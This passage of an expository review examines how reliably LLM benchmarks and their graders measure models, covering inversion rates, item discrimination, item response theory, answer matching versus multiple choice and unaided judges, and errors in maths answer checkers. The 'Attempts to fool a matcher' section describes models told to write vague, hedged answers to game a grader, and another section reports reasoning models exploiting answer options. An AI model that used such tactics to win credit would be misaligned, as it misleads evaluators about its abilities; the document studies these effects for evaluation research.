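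"Objective" could instead describe the questions. People may disagree about how someone in a story feels, so the answer key to such a question records an opinion. SIQA's poor score fits that reading, but CommonsenseQA scored higher than SuperGPQA and AMC, whose questions leave much less room for opinion.

MMLU-Pro's score also contains an error. The pooled inversion rate is an average of the four family rates, weighted by the number of pairs, so the pooled CAD must lie between the lowest and highest family scores. MMLU-Pro's family scores run from 0.51 to 0.57, but its pooled score is 0.36. Recomputing the pooled scores from the family scores gives 0.55 for MMLU-Pro and matches the published scores of the other 14 benchmarks to within 0.01. A score of 0.55 would move MMLU-Pro from 14th to sixth in the study's overall quality ranking. An appendix gives 0.54, but it also gives every other benchmark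 a higher score than the main table does (0.49 instead of 0.23 for SIQA), so it does not show which figure is wrong.

### How difficulty changes the inversion rate

Even with perfect grading and flawless items, some inversions will occur, because strong models make occasional mistakes and weak models sometimes succeed. If the two models' errors are independent, the expected rate is:

inversion rate = (1 − p_strong) × p_weak

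Here p_strong and p_weak are the two models' accuracies. On a hard benchmark where they score 50% and 2%, the rate is 0.5 × 0.02 = 1%, which gives a CAD of 0.89. On an easier one where they score 60% and 40%, the rate is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% and the CAD is 0.15. Under Qian and colleagues' thresholds, the first benchmark is good and the second has "significant quality issues", even though both are graded perfectly.

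At the extremes, accuracy determines the result. An inversion requires the weaker model to be right, so the inversion rate cannot exceed that model's accuracy. Qian and colleagues point to Llama's near-perfect scores of 1.00 on AIME and 0.98 on OmniMath. But the smaller Llama model's accuracy was 0% and 0.2% on those benchmarks, so the family could not have scored lower.

AIME's pooled score is also based on very little data. The benchmark has 30 problems and therefore 300 comparisons, and a CAD of 0.85 corresponds to four inversions. Chance could easily have added or removed a few. The main text reports greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next word, but the appendix lists a temperature of 0.7. If the appendix is correct, another run would probably have produced different inversions.

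The last column of the table gives the rates expected under the independence formula, calculated from the published accuracies of all ten pairs. All the observed rates are lower than the expected ones, because items differ in difficulty and both models tend to get hard items wrong. Still, the expected and observed rates have a correlation of 0.85 across the 15 benchmarks, or 0.77 without SIQA. (Using 0.55 for MMLU-Pro changes the first figure to 0.84.) So most of the variation in this measure of item quality can be predicted from the published accuracies alone.

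Dividing the observed rate by the expected one removes much of this effect. One minus this ratio is a form of Loevinger's H, which test designers have used since the 1940s. The ratio is lowest for AIME (0.19) and ARC (0.21) and highest for SIQA (0.62) and OmniMath (0.60). MMLU-Pro's is 0.60 or 0.35, depending on which of its scores is right. SIQA still looks weak after the adjustment, and its items may deserve inspection. Its questions have three options, so guessing should score about 33%, but the smallest DeepSeek model scored 24.9%. The grader may have been unable to read some of the answers. The adjusted figures still do not separate automatically scored benchmarks from judged ones.

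A judged group would not have made CAD a good test of graders either. A judge that ignored correctness and accepted a random 98% of answers would have an inversion rate of 0.02 × 0.98, or about 2%. Its CAD would be 0.79, higher than that of 13 of the 15 benchmarks. A broken program that rejected a random 98% of answers would have the same CAD. Youden's index J would be 0 for both.

Qian and colleagues also use CAD to build shorter benchmarks. They selected the best 35% of items by CAD and by how well the items spread the models out. The resulting ranking had a tau of 0.93 against the full benchmarks, and the average tau between rankings from repeated random samples of items rose from 0.59 to 0.69. Choosing items that most models get right raised agreement between samples almost as much, to 0.68, but gave a tau of only 0.87 against the full benchmarks. Choosing items of medium difficulty gave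 the same 0.93, but agreement between samples was only 0.51. CAD therefore seems to add something to selection by difficulty, mainly by combining high agreement between samples with a ranking close to the full one.

### The same items with different models

An inversion in a single run may be luck. To reduce this problem, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, collected 20 answers from every model to every item. They ranked six models by overall accuracy on the benchmark. For each item, they found the success rates that best fit the answers without ever falling from a weaker model to a stronger one, and measured how much worse these fit than the observed success rates. They used simulations to estimate how large this difference could get by chance, and flagged an item if a difference as large as the item's would arise at most 5% of the time when the true success rates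 never fall.

| Benchmark | Items flagged, Qwen3 models | Qwen2.5 models | Models from several families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 48.2% | 57.6% |
| MMLU | 31.8% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| TriviaQA | 25.3% | 25.8% | 37.0% |
| PopQA | 20.0% | 20.3% | 27.5% |
| GSM8K | 8.9% | 3.8% | 28.1% |
| MATH | 8.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% |

All six benchmarks have fixed answers, but the share of flagged items ranges from about chance level to more than half, so scoring by rule does not guarantee orderly items. The two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU, have the highest rates, and the lowest come mostly from mathematics. PopQA and TriviaQA, which ask for short factual answers, are usually in between.

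The share of flagged items depends heavily on which models are tested. On GSM8K, it rose from 3.8% to 28.1% when Hu and colleagues replaced the Qwen2.5 models with a mixture of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models, although the items and scoring rules stayed the same. Two models of different origin may be good at different things, so a sound item can favour the one with the lower total score. Hu and colleagues therefore treat a flag as a reason to review an item, not as proof of a fault. They did find real content and scoring problems among the flagged items, and describe one from each benchmark.

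A lack of inversions doesn't make an item useful. On 62% of PopQA items, the fitted success rates did not rise from the weakest Qwen3 model to the strongest. Many of these items would produce few or no inversions, but an evaluator could learn almost nothing from them about which model is better.

### Discrimination and question format

Item discrimination, the correlation between an item and the rest of the benchmark, is a better measure than the inversion rate because it uses all the models at once. It also depends on difficulty, as comparing MMLU with its successor MMLU-Pro shows. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* compares the MMLU results described earlier with the results of 72 models on 1,000 MMLU-Pro items. The MMLU models date from before November 2023, and the MMLU-Pro models from after June 2024. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question instead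 of four, and its creators had experts review the items.

| Share of models that solve the item | MMLU items | Mean discrimination | MMLU-Pro items | Mean discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 20–40% | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 40–60% | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 60–80% | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 80% or more | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

Average item discrimination is 0.23 for MMLU and 0.46 for MMLU-Pro. More than half of this gap comes from differences in difficulty. Most MMLU-Pro items were easy for the newer models, and items that few models solve discriminate poorly in both benchmarks. If MMLU-Pro had the same mix of difficulties as MMLU, its average would be 0.33. The remaining advantage of 0.10 could come from the extra options and the expert review, or from the difference between the two groups of models.

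In the first row, a quarter of the MMLU items have success rates below 20%, lower than the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Models must have tended to choose a particular wrong option on many of these items, or the answer key must be wrong.

Resampling the models suggests that discrimination estimates are fairly stable when there are enough models. The researchers drew groups of 72 models from a pool of 122, and the resulting discriminations on MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.97 on average with the original ones. With 11 models, as in *Benchmark²*, the discrimination of a single item would have a standard error of roughly 0.3, which is too large to judge that item with much confidence.

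The only one of these item-level studies to include a model-graded benchmark in its item statistics is Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*. They analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks with answers from 12 models. Their method comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing that describes each item with a curve:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

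Here θ is a model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The steepness of the curve, a, determines how sharply the item separates models just below its difficulty from those just above it. The floor c is the success rate of very weak models, which can still guess, and the ceiling d is the success rate of very strong ones. Grading errors change both c and d. Under the straight-line relation from the previous section, a free-response item with a true floor of 0 and a true ceiling of 1 will have an observed floor of 1 − sp and an observed ceiling of se. A lenient grader therefore makes an item look guessable, and a strict one makes even very strong models appear to fail it some of the time. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the same type of curve to look for mislabelled items and traced some of the errors to mechanical rules and others to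 older automatic judges.

Chinese SimpleQA, a set of 3,000 short factual questions, was the only model-graded benchmark in the analysis by Zhou and colleagues. It ranked first overall and third for discrimination, behind MATH and GSM8K and ahead of the eight others. (The published totals omit the difficulty rank in most rows, but adding it leaves Chinese SimpleQA first.) It also had the lowest floor, which suggests that the grader accepted few wrong answers. It ranked only ninth for ceiling, possibly because the grader was strict, the answer keys were faulty or even the best models didn't know some of the facts.

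This result contradicts the idea that model grading necessarily makes items worse, but it concerns one benchmark and the narrow task of matching answers to a reference. Answer format explains the ranking better than the grading method does. The four multiple-choice benchmarks came seventh, eighth, ninth and last for discrimination. Five of the six free-response benchmarks were in the top six, whether they were graded by string matching, unit tests or a model.

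The curves are uncertain because each has four parameters fitted to only 12 right-or-wrong results. Zhou and colleagues checked their stability by refitting them on random subsets of the items. The new values had correlations between 0.74 and 0.95 with the original ones, but the refits used results from the same 12 models.

Selecting items for high discrimination can also be a mistake. Four of the 12 models were deliberately weak, and the 1,000 items with the steepest curves mainly separated those four from the rest. Without the weak models, scores on these items had practically no variance. Zhou and colleagues had more success selecting items by Fisher information, which indicates how precisely an item measures a model of a given ability. They compared rankings of the stronger models with a ranking based on public votes. All the items gave a tau of 0.24, while the 1,000 items with the most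 Fisher information gave 0.90. With so few models, 0.90 means that one pair was in the wrong order, and the voters' ranking also depends on human judgement.

### Changing the score and keeping the items

Researchers who train models need benchmarks that give useful results early, when the models are small. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured this on 30 benchmarks, all scored by rule. They define signal as the largest score gap between any two comparable models, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved near the end of training), also divided by the average. When the ratio of signal to noise is high, the differences between models are large compared with the random movement of each model's score.

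The team trained pairs of small models on different data and checked whether their ranking matched that of the corresponding large models. Differences in the ratio accounted for 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often the rankings matched.

They also changed the score while keeping the items. In place of a right-or-wrong mark, they used bits per byte, which measures how improbable the model finds the text of the correct answer. These are the ratios for models with a billion parameters:

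| Benchmark | Right-or-wrong score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 61.8 |
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 |

With right-or-wrong marks, the ratio varies by a factor of more than 20 between benchmarks that all use fixed rules. Mathematics and code have the lowest ratios, although their programmatic graders are some of the most rigorous. The reason is again difficulty, as models of this size solve so few of the problems that their scores are all close to zero. The same graders would give a strong signal for better models. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a test suite designed to address this problem, with an easier set of tasks for decisions about small models and a main set for the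 final training runs.

The second column shows how much information a right-or-wrong mark discards. A model that almost solves a problem gets the same zero as one that writes nonsense, while bits per byte distinguishes the two. Switching to bits per byte raised the share of correct predictions about larger models from 68% to 95% on MBPP, but on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, it raised the error in forecasts of a large model's score from 7.6% to 27.8%. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, and it measures the probability the model assigns to one particular solution instead of checking the solution the model would write.

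Some of the noise comes from particular questions or formats. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, has little statistical variability by the usual calculation, but its scores jump from checkpoint to checkpoint. In MMLU, the 16 subjects with the best ratios gave more reliable predictions than all 57. Heineman and colleagues suggest that wrong labels may be one reason, because 10 of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the worst ratios. This evidence is thin, since chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven.

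### What a direct comparison would require

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing a suitable dataset in *BenchBench*. They had language models write 16,669 new questions in computer science, medicine, mathematics and social reasoning, and kept 14,893 after removing defective ones. A panel of models then answered them. Fixed rules scored about 78% of the roughly 152,000 answers, and a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the other 22% with a rubric and a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues calculated difficulty and discrimination only for the items scored by rule, so their statistics do not allow a comparison with the judged items.

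Models that wrote more defective questions also wrote questions with lower discrimination, with a reported correlation of −0.62. That figure comes from six question-writing models, too few to rule out chance.

Including the judged items would not have isolated the effect of the scoring method. The judge scored open-ended and structured questions, while the rules scored mostly multiple-choice questions, so any difference could come from the format. Unlike a fixed rule, the judge could also declare a question broken and was told to do so when uncertain, which would remove the answers that are hard to grade.

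A fair test would keep the questions, models and stored answers the same and change only the grader. Experts would need to mark a sample of answers from every model to measure each grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model.

For both graders, the test would have to compare items against the same outside measure of ability, such as a total based on the experts' marks. If a judge favours one model everywhere, that bias will affect both its verdicts on an item and its total for the other items, so the item will appear to discriminate well. Both graders would also have to use the same scale. Awarding partial credit gives a judge an advantage over a right-or-wrong rule even if its judgement is no better, as the results for bits per byte suggest.

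The test would also need several judges, several runs of each and more than one type of task. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured agreement within panels of judges on a scale where 1 is perfect. Model panels reached 0.97 when rating how similar two sentences were but only 0.57 when rating summaries, while human panels reached 0.98 and 0.93. A comparison based only on short answers would therefore make model judges look more dependable than they are on longer work. But longer work has no fixed scoring rule to compare the judges with, so even a well-designed test could cover only questions that both a rule and a judge can score.

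No published study appears to have carried out this comparison in full.

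## Multiple choice, reference matching and unaided judging on the same questions

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) made part of this comparison for questions with short answers in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They put the same questions to models with and without answer options and graded the results in several ways. Multiple choice gives the same verdict on every rerun, but it agreed poorly with the verdicts they took as true. A model doing reference matching agreed with those verdicts almost perfectly, but the same model did much worse when it judged answers without the key. Access to the key mattered more than whether a rule or a model did the grading.

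### Agreement on mathematics problems

The clearest results come from MATH, a set of competition problems. Chandak and colleagues studied the answers that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave to the hardest problems in the set. As the ground truth, they used verdicts from MATH-Verify, a program that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equal. A multiple-choice version of the same problems already existed.

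They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which Aman Singh Thakur and colleagues had recommended in a 2024 study of model judges on TriviaQA. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

chance agreement = m² + (1 − m)²

Here m is the average of the two graders' acceptance rates. Suppose a model answers 100 problems twice, once in free form and once with options:

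| | Right with options | Wrong with options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts free-form answer | 47 | 5 | 52 |
| Checker rejects free-form answer | 29 | 19 | 48 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The two verdicts agree on 66 problems. The average acceptance rate is 0.64, so chance agreement is 0.54 and π = (0.66 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.26. Cohen's kappa would be 0.31. Kappa takes each grader's acceptance rate as given, so it penalises a large difference between the two rates less than π does. When one grader is the standard of truth, that difference is itself an error.

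These counts are invented, but they fit what Chandak and colleagues reported: a true accuracy of about 52%, a pi of 0.26 for multiple choice, and 85% of its errors in the model's favour. The results for all the methods were:

| Grading method | Scott's pi with MATH-Verify |
|---|---|
| The option the model finds most probable as a continuation of the question | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
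| The model accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek v3 judges the free-form answer without the key | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matches the free-form answer to the key | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 matches the free-form answer to the key | 0.98 |

A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters did far better than a judge with 671 billion parameters and no answer key. The third row shows that an average can be accurate even when individual problems are often scored wrongly. When the model had to accept the right option and reject all the others, it scored about 50%, close to the true 52%, but it often got credit for problems it could not solve in free form.

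The design partly explains the low figures for multiple choice. The matchers and the judge graded the same free-form answers as MATH-Verify, whereas multiple choice required the model to answer every problem again. Any random variation between the two attempts counts as disagreement, even if the options don't reveal the answer. The ground truth is also a rule-based checker, so a pi of 0.98 shows that a matcher can reproduce a good rule but doesn't show that it improves on one. Some of the remaining disagreements may be the checker's mistakes.

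A larger test gave a similar result. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark drawn from South Korea's college entrance exam, used GPT-5 as its matcher and compared it with a fixed rule on questions with whole-number answers. The two agreed on 99.31% of the 70,431 responses in which the rule could find a final answer. GPT-5 was more lenient in 351 of the 483 disagreements and stricter in the other 132. *KCSAT-ML* reports no systematic tendency in this, but a split that uneven is very unlikely to be chance. More importantly, the rule found no answer in another 24,641 responses, about a quarter of the total.

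### Answering from the options alone

Multiple choice overrates models partly because the options contain information. To find out how much, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items it had not trained on:

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag (everyday situations) | 25% | 93% |
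| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

On MMMU-Pro, the classifier saw neither the question nor the image. It scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned version whose makers had tried to remove shortcuts of this kind.

Some of the clues are easy to spot. One MMLU-Pro question asks which cell components bacteria lack, and the correct option is much longer than the other nine. Another asks for a change in entropy, and the correct option, 0, is the only one without a unit. Options written by language models seem to make the problem worse. The classifier did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro's extra options, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote, should have made guessing harder.

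The classifier shows that the clues exist, but a model that can read the question may not use them. Without special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 stronger models on the options alone, also without special training. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

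Balepur and colleagues argue that a model's success in answering from the options alone is not always a flaw. They read 180 of the models' reasoning traces on ARC and found that the models sometimes relied on superficial cues, but more often recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When a model tried to reconstruct the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then chose the correct answer, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice items, applies this distinction by flagging an item only if models can answer it from the options and their guess at the question is wrong.

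Reconstructing a hidden question takes knowledge, but a score that includes such successes overstates how often the model could answer without options, as people normally ask it to.

The more direct test is to compare the same model's scores with and without options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, did this for 27 models on 15 benchmarks, using fixed rules to grade the free-form answers. They allowed for lucky guesses by subtracting the score a model would get if it guessed blindly whenever it could not solve a question:

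exploitation = A_options − [ A_free + (1 − A_free) / k ]

Here A_options and A_free are the model's accuracies with and without options, and k is the number of options. In the invented MATH example, blind guessing would raise the score from 52% to 64%, so the remaining 12 of the 24 extra points would count as exploitation.

Raman and colleagues found that large models that could reason after seeing the options scored well above their free-form level. Multiple choice remained a good proxy for free-form performance when models reasoned before seeing the options and then had to choose immediately. This doesn't work for models trained to always reason before answering, because they start reasoning again when the options appear. Replacing one option with "No other option is correct" reduced the advantage, but making the wrong options harder did not reliably reduce it. The conference summary of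 *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading guide to its mistake.

### Why matching is usually easier than judging

A judge without an answer key has to work out whether an answer is correct, which can be nearly as hard as answering the question. A matcher doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen models of various sizes on MMLU-Pro and MATH questions and found that they were about as good at producing answers as at judging whether each option, shown separately, was correct, though the smaller models were worse at judging.

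Matching an answer to a key may not require the question. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier of 210 million parameters to do this matching. Hiding the question from it reduced its accuracy from 97.7% to 97.3% on multiple-choice tasks and made no difference in mathematics. On questions about a text passage, accuracy fell from 89.2% to 84.2%, since whether two phrases are equivalent can depend on the question.

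Chandak and colleagues also describe a task where matching an answer to a reference is harder than checking it directly. Suppose a question asks for a graph (a network of points and links) in which the shortest path between two given points has a certain length. Many graphs qualify, so a matcher would need a key that lists them all. It would then have to decide whether the submitted graph has the same structure as any graph on the list, a problem called graph isomorphism. (The paper describes this problem as NP-hard, but no one has proved that.) A short program can check the answer directly by measuring the shortest path, which is quick. In such cases, a program that tests the required property is better than either kind of model grader.

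An incomplete key causes the same problem with ordinary questions. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that judges without a key tend to accept wrong answers, while graders that rely only on a key give low scores to correct answers the key omits. Averaging the scores of several such graders does not help, because they all use the same incomplete key.

When answers are longer, a grader must also decide how much of the key a response has to cover. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested models on legal questions with official answers, and compared a matcher's verdicts on GPT-4o's responses with those of human raters. They agreed 88.3% of the time. The matcher accepted 85% of the responses the raters considered correct and rejected 97% of those they considered wrong, so it gave GPT-4o a score of 62%, compared with the raters' 72%. It often rejected answers that were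 accurate but less specific than the official one.

### Human grading of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond

Mathematics is easy to score by matching because its answers are short and precise. To test answers in ordinary language, Chandak and colleagues graded responses by hand on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, the 198 GPQA questions that the benchmark's creators consider the best.

Many of the questions cannot be answered properly without their options. Some ask "Which of the following is correct?", and others rely on the options to show how specific the answer should be. For MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek v3 first rated the roughly 12,000 questions from 1 to 10 on whether a model could answer them without options. About 5,500 scored at least 8, and the researchers drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects. Four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B) answered 200 each. On GPQA-Diamond,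 all four models answered every question.

Two of the researchers then independently graded every response, using web searches and calculators. They accepted numerical answers within 1% of the answer key. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one correct answer. Only 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions met both criteria. The filtering removed a large share of law, psychology and history questions, so the results apply mainly to scientific and technical subjects.

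On the remaining questions, the best matchers, recent DeepSeek and Llama models, agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Small Qwen3 models came close. Judges without the reference answer, even strong reasoning models such as o4-mini, agreed less well with human graders, and multiple choice agreed least. In more than 80% of their errors as judges, DeepSeek v3 and o4-mini accepted answers that people had marked wrong.

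This test favours matchers because the human graders also compared each response with the key, since few people could assess graduate-level answers in so many subjects from their own knowledge. If a key was wrong, the graders and the matcher would both have rejected a correct answer, and an unaided judge that accepted it would have been marked wrong. The results show that current models can apply a key nearly as well as people can, but they do not show whether the keys are correct. A stronger judge than those in the study would also solve more of the questions itself, which should narrow the gap between judges and matchers.

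### Which models changed rank

Chandak and colleagues also ranked 17 models on the questions that had passed the filter, once by multiple choice and once by reference matching. On GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 points without the options, and the best model scored about 60%. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout in the GPQA-Diamond ranking. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Some of these changes were statistically significant.

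The researchers suggest that the models that rose had been trained mainly for conversation, where questions come without answer options. This is plausible but untested. The human grades cover only four models, so they cannot confirm the new ranking.

Replacing the matcher changed much less. Rankings differed slightly between DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B, but not significantly, and none of the three seemed to favour its own answers. With Llama 4 Scout as the matcher, free-form testing cost less in total than multiple choice. Models wrote longer responses when they had options, often solving the problem first and then going through the options one by one if none matched their answer.

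### Attempts to fool a matcher

A matcher could still reward a model for giving several possible answers. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B to write misleading answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond questions, and had four small models match them to the answer keys. Some answers were just long, some were vague and offered several possibilities when the model was unsure, and some began with the most likely answer and later contradicted it.

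These tricks generally lowered scores. One question asks how the wavelengths emitted by a lithium ion compare with those of hydrogen. The plain answer was that they are one ninth as long. The evasive answer was that they are shorter, "often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number", which omits the number needed for a match. The result is less reassuring than it seems, because the models may have lost marks for giving less information, and a skilled cheat would keep the information and add to it.

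When the matcher could only accept or reject answers, the vague answers turned a rejection into an acceptance on at most 9% of GPQA-Diamond questions. When it could give partial credit, they raised the score on 13% to 49% of questions, depending on the models. Many of these increases may be small random changes, and average scores often fell despite them. But with partial credit, Qwen2.5-7B's vague answers averaged slightly higher than its plain ones in seven of eight comparisons.

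The choice of matcher also mattered. On GPQA-Diamond, Gemma-2-2B accepted far more answers than the other three matchers, including every answer in some groups. A small model with an answer key is therefore not necessarily a good grader. Khatore and colleagues used fixed instructions for the misleading answers, so their study does not cover attacks refined by trial and error against a particular matcher.

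### What extraction by pattern does to scores

The alternative to a matcher is a fixed extraction rule, usually based on a regular expression, a formula that describes a pattern of text. In 2023, *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* found that string matching underestimated every model tested on short factual questions, but that matching with regular expressions still ranked the models as people did.

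Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found much larger effects on rankings. They asked 36 open models, with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters, to finish their responses with "Final answer:" and the answer. A regular expression looked for that phrase, and a rule suited to the task compared what followed with the key. The researchers took the true verdicts from a large matcher, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which agreed with human graders on 97.5% of 3,212 responses. The table shows how much the fixed rules changed scores and average ranks for some of the models:

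| Model and task | Change in score | Due to failed extraction | Due to failed comparison | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, questions about a passage | −30.8 | 0.0 | −30.8 | down 1.5 |

Llama 3 70B often failed to use the required phrase. On MATH, the rule found no answer in 92% of its responses, and the model's score fell by 73 points. Qwen3 32B nearly always used the phrase, but the text after it often did not match the answer key. Gemma 3 4B rose six places on multiple choice with almost no change in its score, because the rule lowered other models' scores. On questions about a passage, it lost 31 points but its rank barely changed, since most other models lost a lot too.

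The matcher's errors are too small to explain the largest of these losses. By Dorner and colleagues' worst-case rule, a grader with 97.5% agreement on each model could reverse the order of two models only if their scores were within 5 points. Small changes in rank among models with similar scores are therefore less certain. The results also depend on the particular pattern used, and a looser one would recover some of the lost answers.

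Stricter instructions are a poor remedy. Telling models to write only the final answer in the required form lowered average accuracy on GSM8K from 73.6% to 43.1%, because they could no longer write out their reasoning. Using the small classifier only when extraction failed did not help much either. On multiple-choice tasks, it raised agreement with the true verdicts from 88.8% to 90.5%, compared with 97.7% when the classifier graded every answer. Most of the rule's errors on those tasks occurred when it had found an answer, so the fallback did not correct them.

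## Wrong answer keys and rigid checkers in mathematics and exam benchmarks

The usual programs for checking mathematics answers score a given answer the same way on every run, but they reject many correct answers, and more from some models than from others. This happens even though mathematics should suit programmatic graders better than any other subject, because most problems have one short answer and a computer can do the algebra. Wrong answer keys cause further repeatable errors in any grader that relies on the key, whether it is a program or a model.

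### The four steps of a maths checker

A maths checker compares a model's response with the answer key in four steps, and a correct answer can fail at any of them. The checker extracts the final answer, parses the text into a mathematical object, normalises it to remove differences in notation, and tests whether the result equals the key.

Extraction fails when a model does not state its answer in the expected wording. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models run by the company Hugging Face, originally searched for the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the old checker found no answer in a response that ended by giving the perimeter of a triangle as 14 + 7√2 inches. A looser rule may pick up the wrong number. HELM, Stanford University's evaluation suite, took the last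 number in each GSM8K response, and Truong and colleagues found that this was sometimes a number repeated from the question.

The old leaderboard checker parsed the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0, and it failed on "100%" and on some intervals and matrices. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that parsing can also alter the expression in the answer key, so the Skywork grader first compares the parsed answer with the key's original text. It runs the full equivalence test only if the two differ.

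Normalisation should make 3.0 match a key of 3. One GSM8K question asks for the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50 each. Truong and colleagues found that the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question writes prices with two decimals. Units are harder to normalise. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes". If the key is "3 hours", a checker that compares the full text rejects both "180 minutes" and a bare 3. A checker that strips units accepts the bare 3, but it would also accept "3 minutes". Developers are still finding faults in normalisation. The change log for the UK AI Security Institute's *MATH*, a program for running the benchmark of that name, lists a May 2026 fix to the handling of dollar signs and spaces.

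The last step is to test whether the answer is equivalent to the key. A plain text comparison rejects 3 + 2x when the key is 2x + 3. Checkers built on SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, can avoid this. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the guide to one such checker, shows x + y passing against y + x, and 1/2 against 0.5. The old leaderboard checker also used SymPy but still rejected 0.333333 for 1/3 and "k = 1" for 1.

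Accepting rounded answers requires a tolerance, and no single tolerance suits every item. The CORE-Bench grader described earlier rejected an answer only about 0.005% away from the key, which a tolerance of 0.01% would have accepted. But Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker with that tolerance and found that it accepted every answer that was off by one from a key of 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000, and none that was off by one from a smaller key. Rounding is harmless in a measured percentage but not in a count, so the person who writes the key has to set the tolerance for each item.

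CORE-Bench's maintainers at Princeton University report that Claude Opus 4.5 gained 53 points on the benchmark, 17 from correcting the grading by hand and the rest from new agent software.

### How often checkers reject correct answers

Xin measured checker errors without human graders. The method rewrites an answer key in a way that cannot change its meaning, then gives the rewrite to the checker as if it were a model's answer, so any rejection is an error. Xin applied this to 4,990 answers and four checkers. Two of the checkers were the same program, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, with one set to read LaTeX (the standard code for typesetting mathematics) and the other to read plain expressions.

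| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Accepted when the answers come only from real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Text-cleaning program from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Text comparison, then numbers, then SymPy | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 57.5% |

Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of notation it claims to handle, so the rows do not cover exactly the same rewrites. The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the full set of 31,266 rewrites. The second checker in the table accepted every rewrite it could parse and fell short only on inputs where it returned no verdict.

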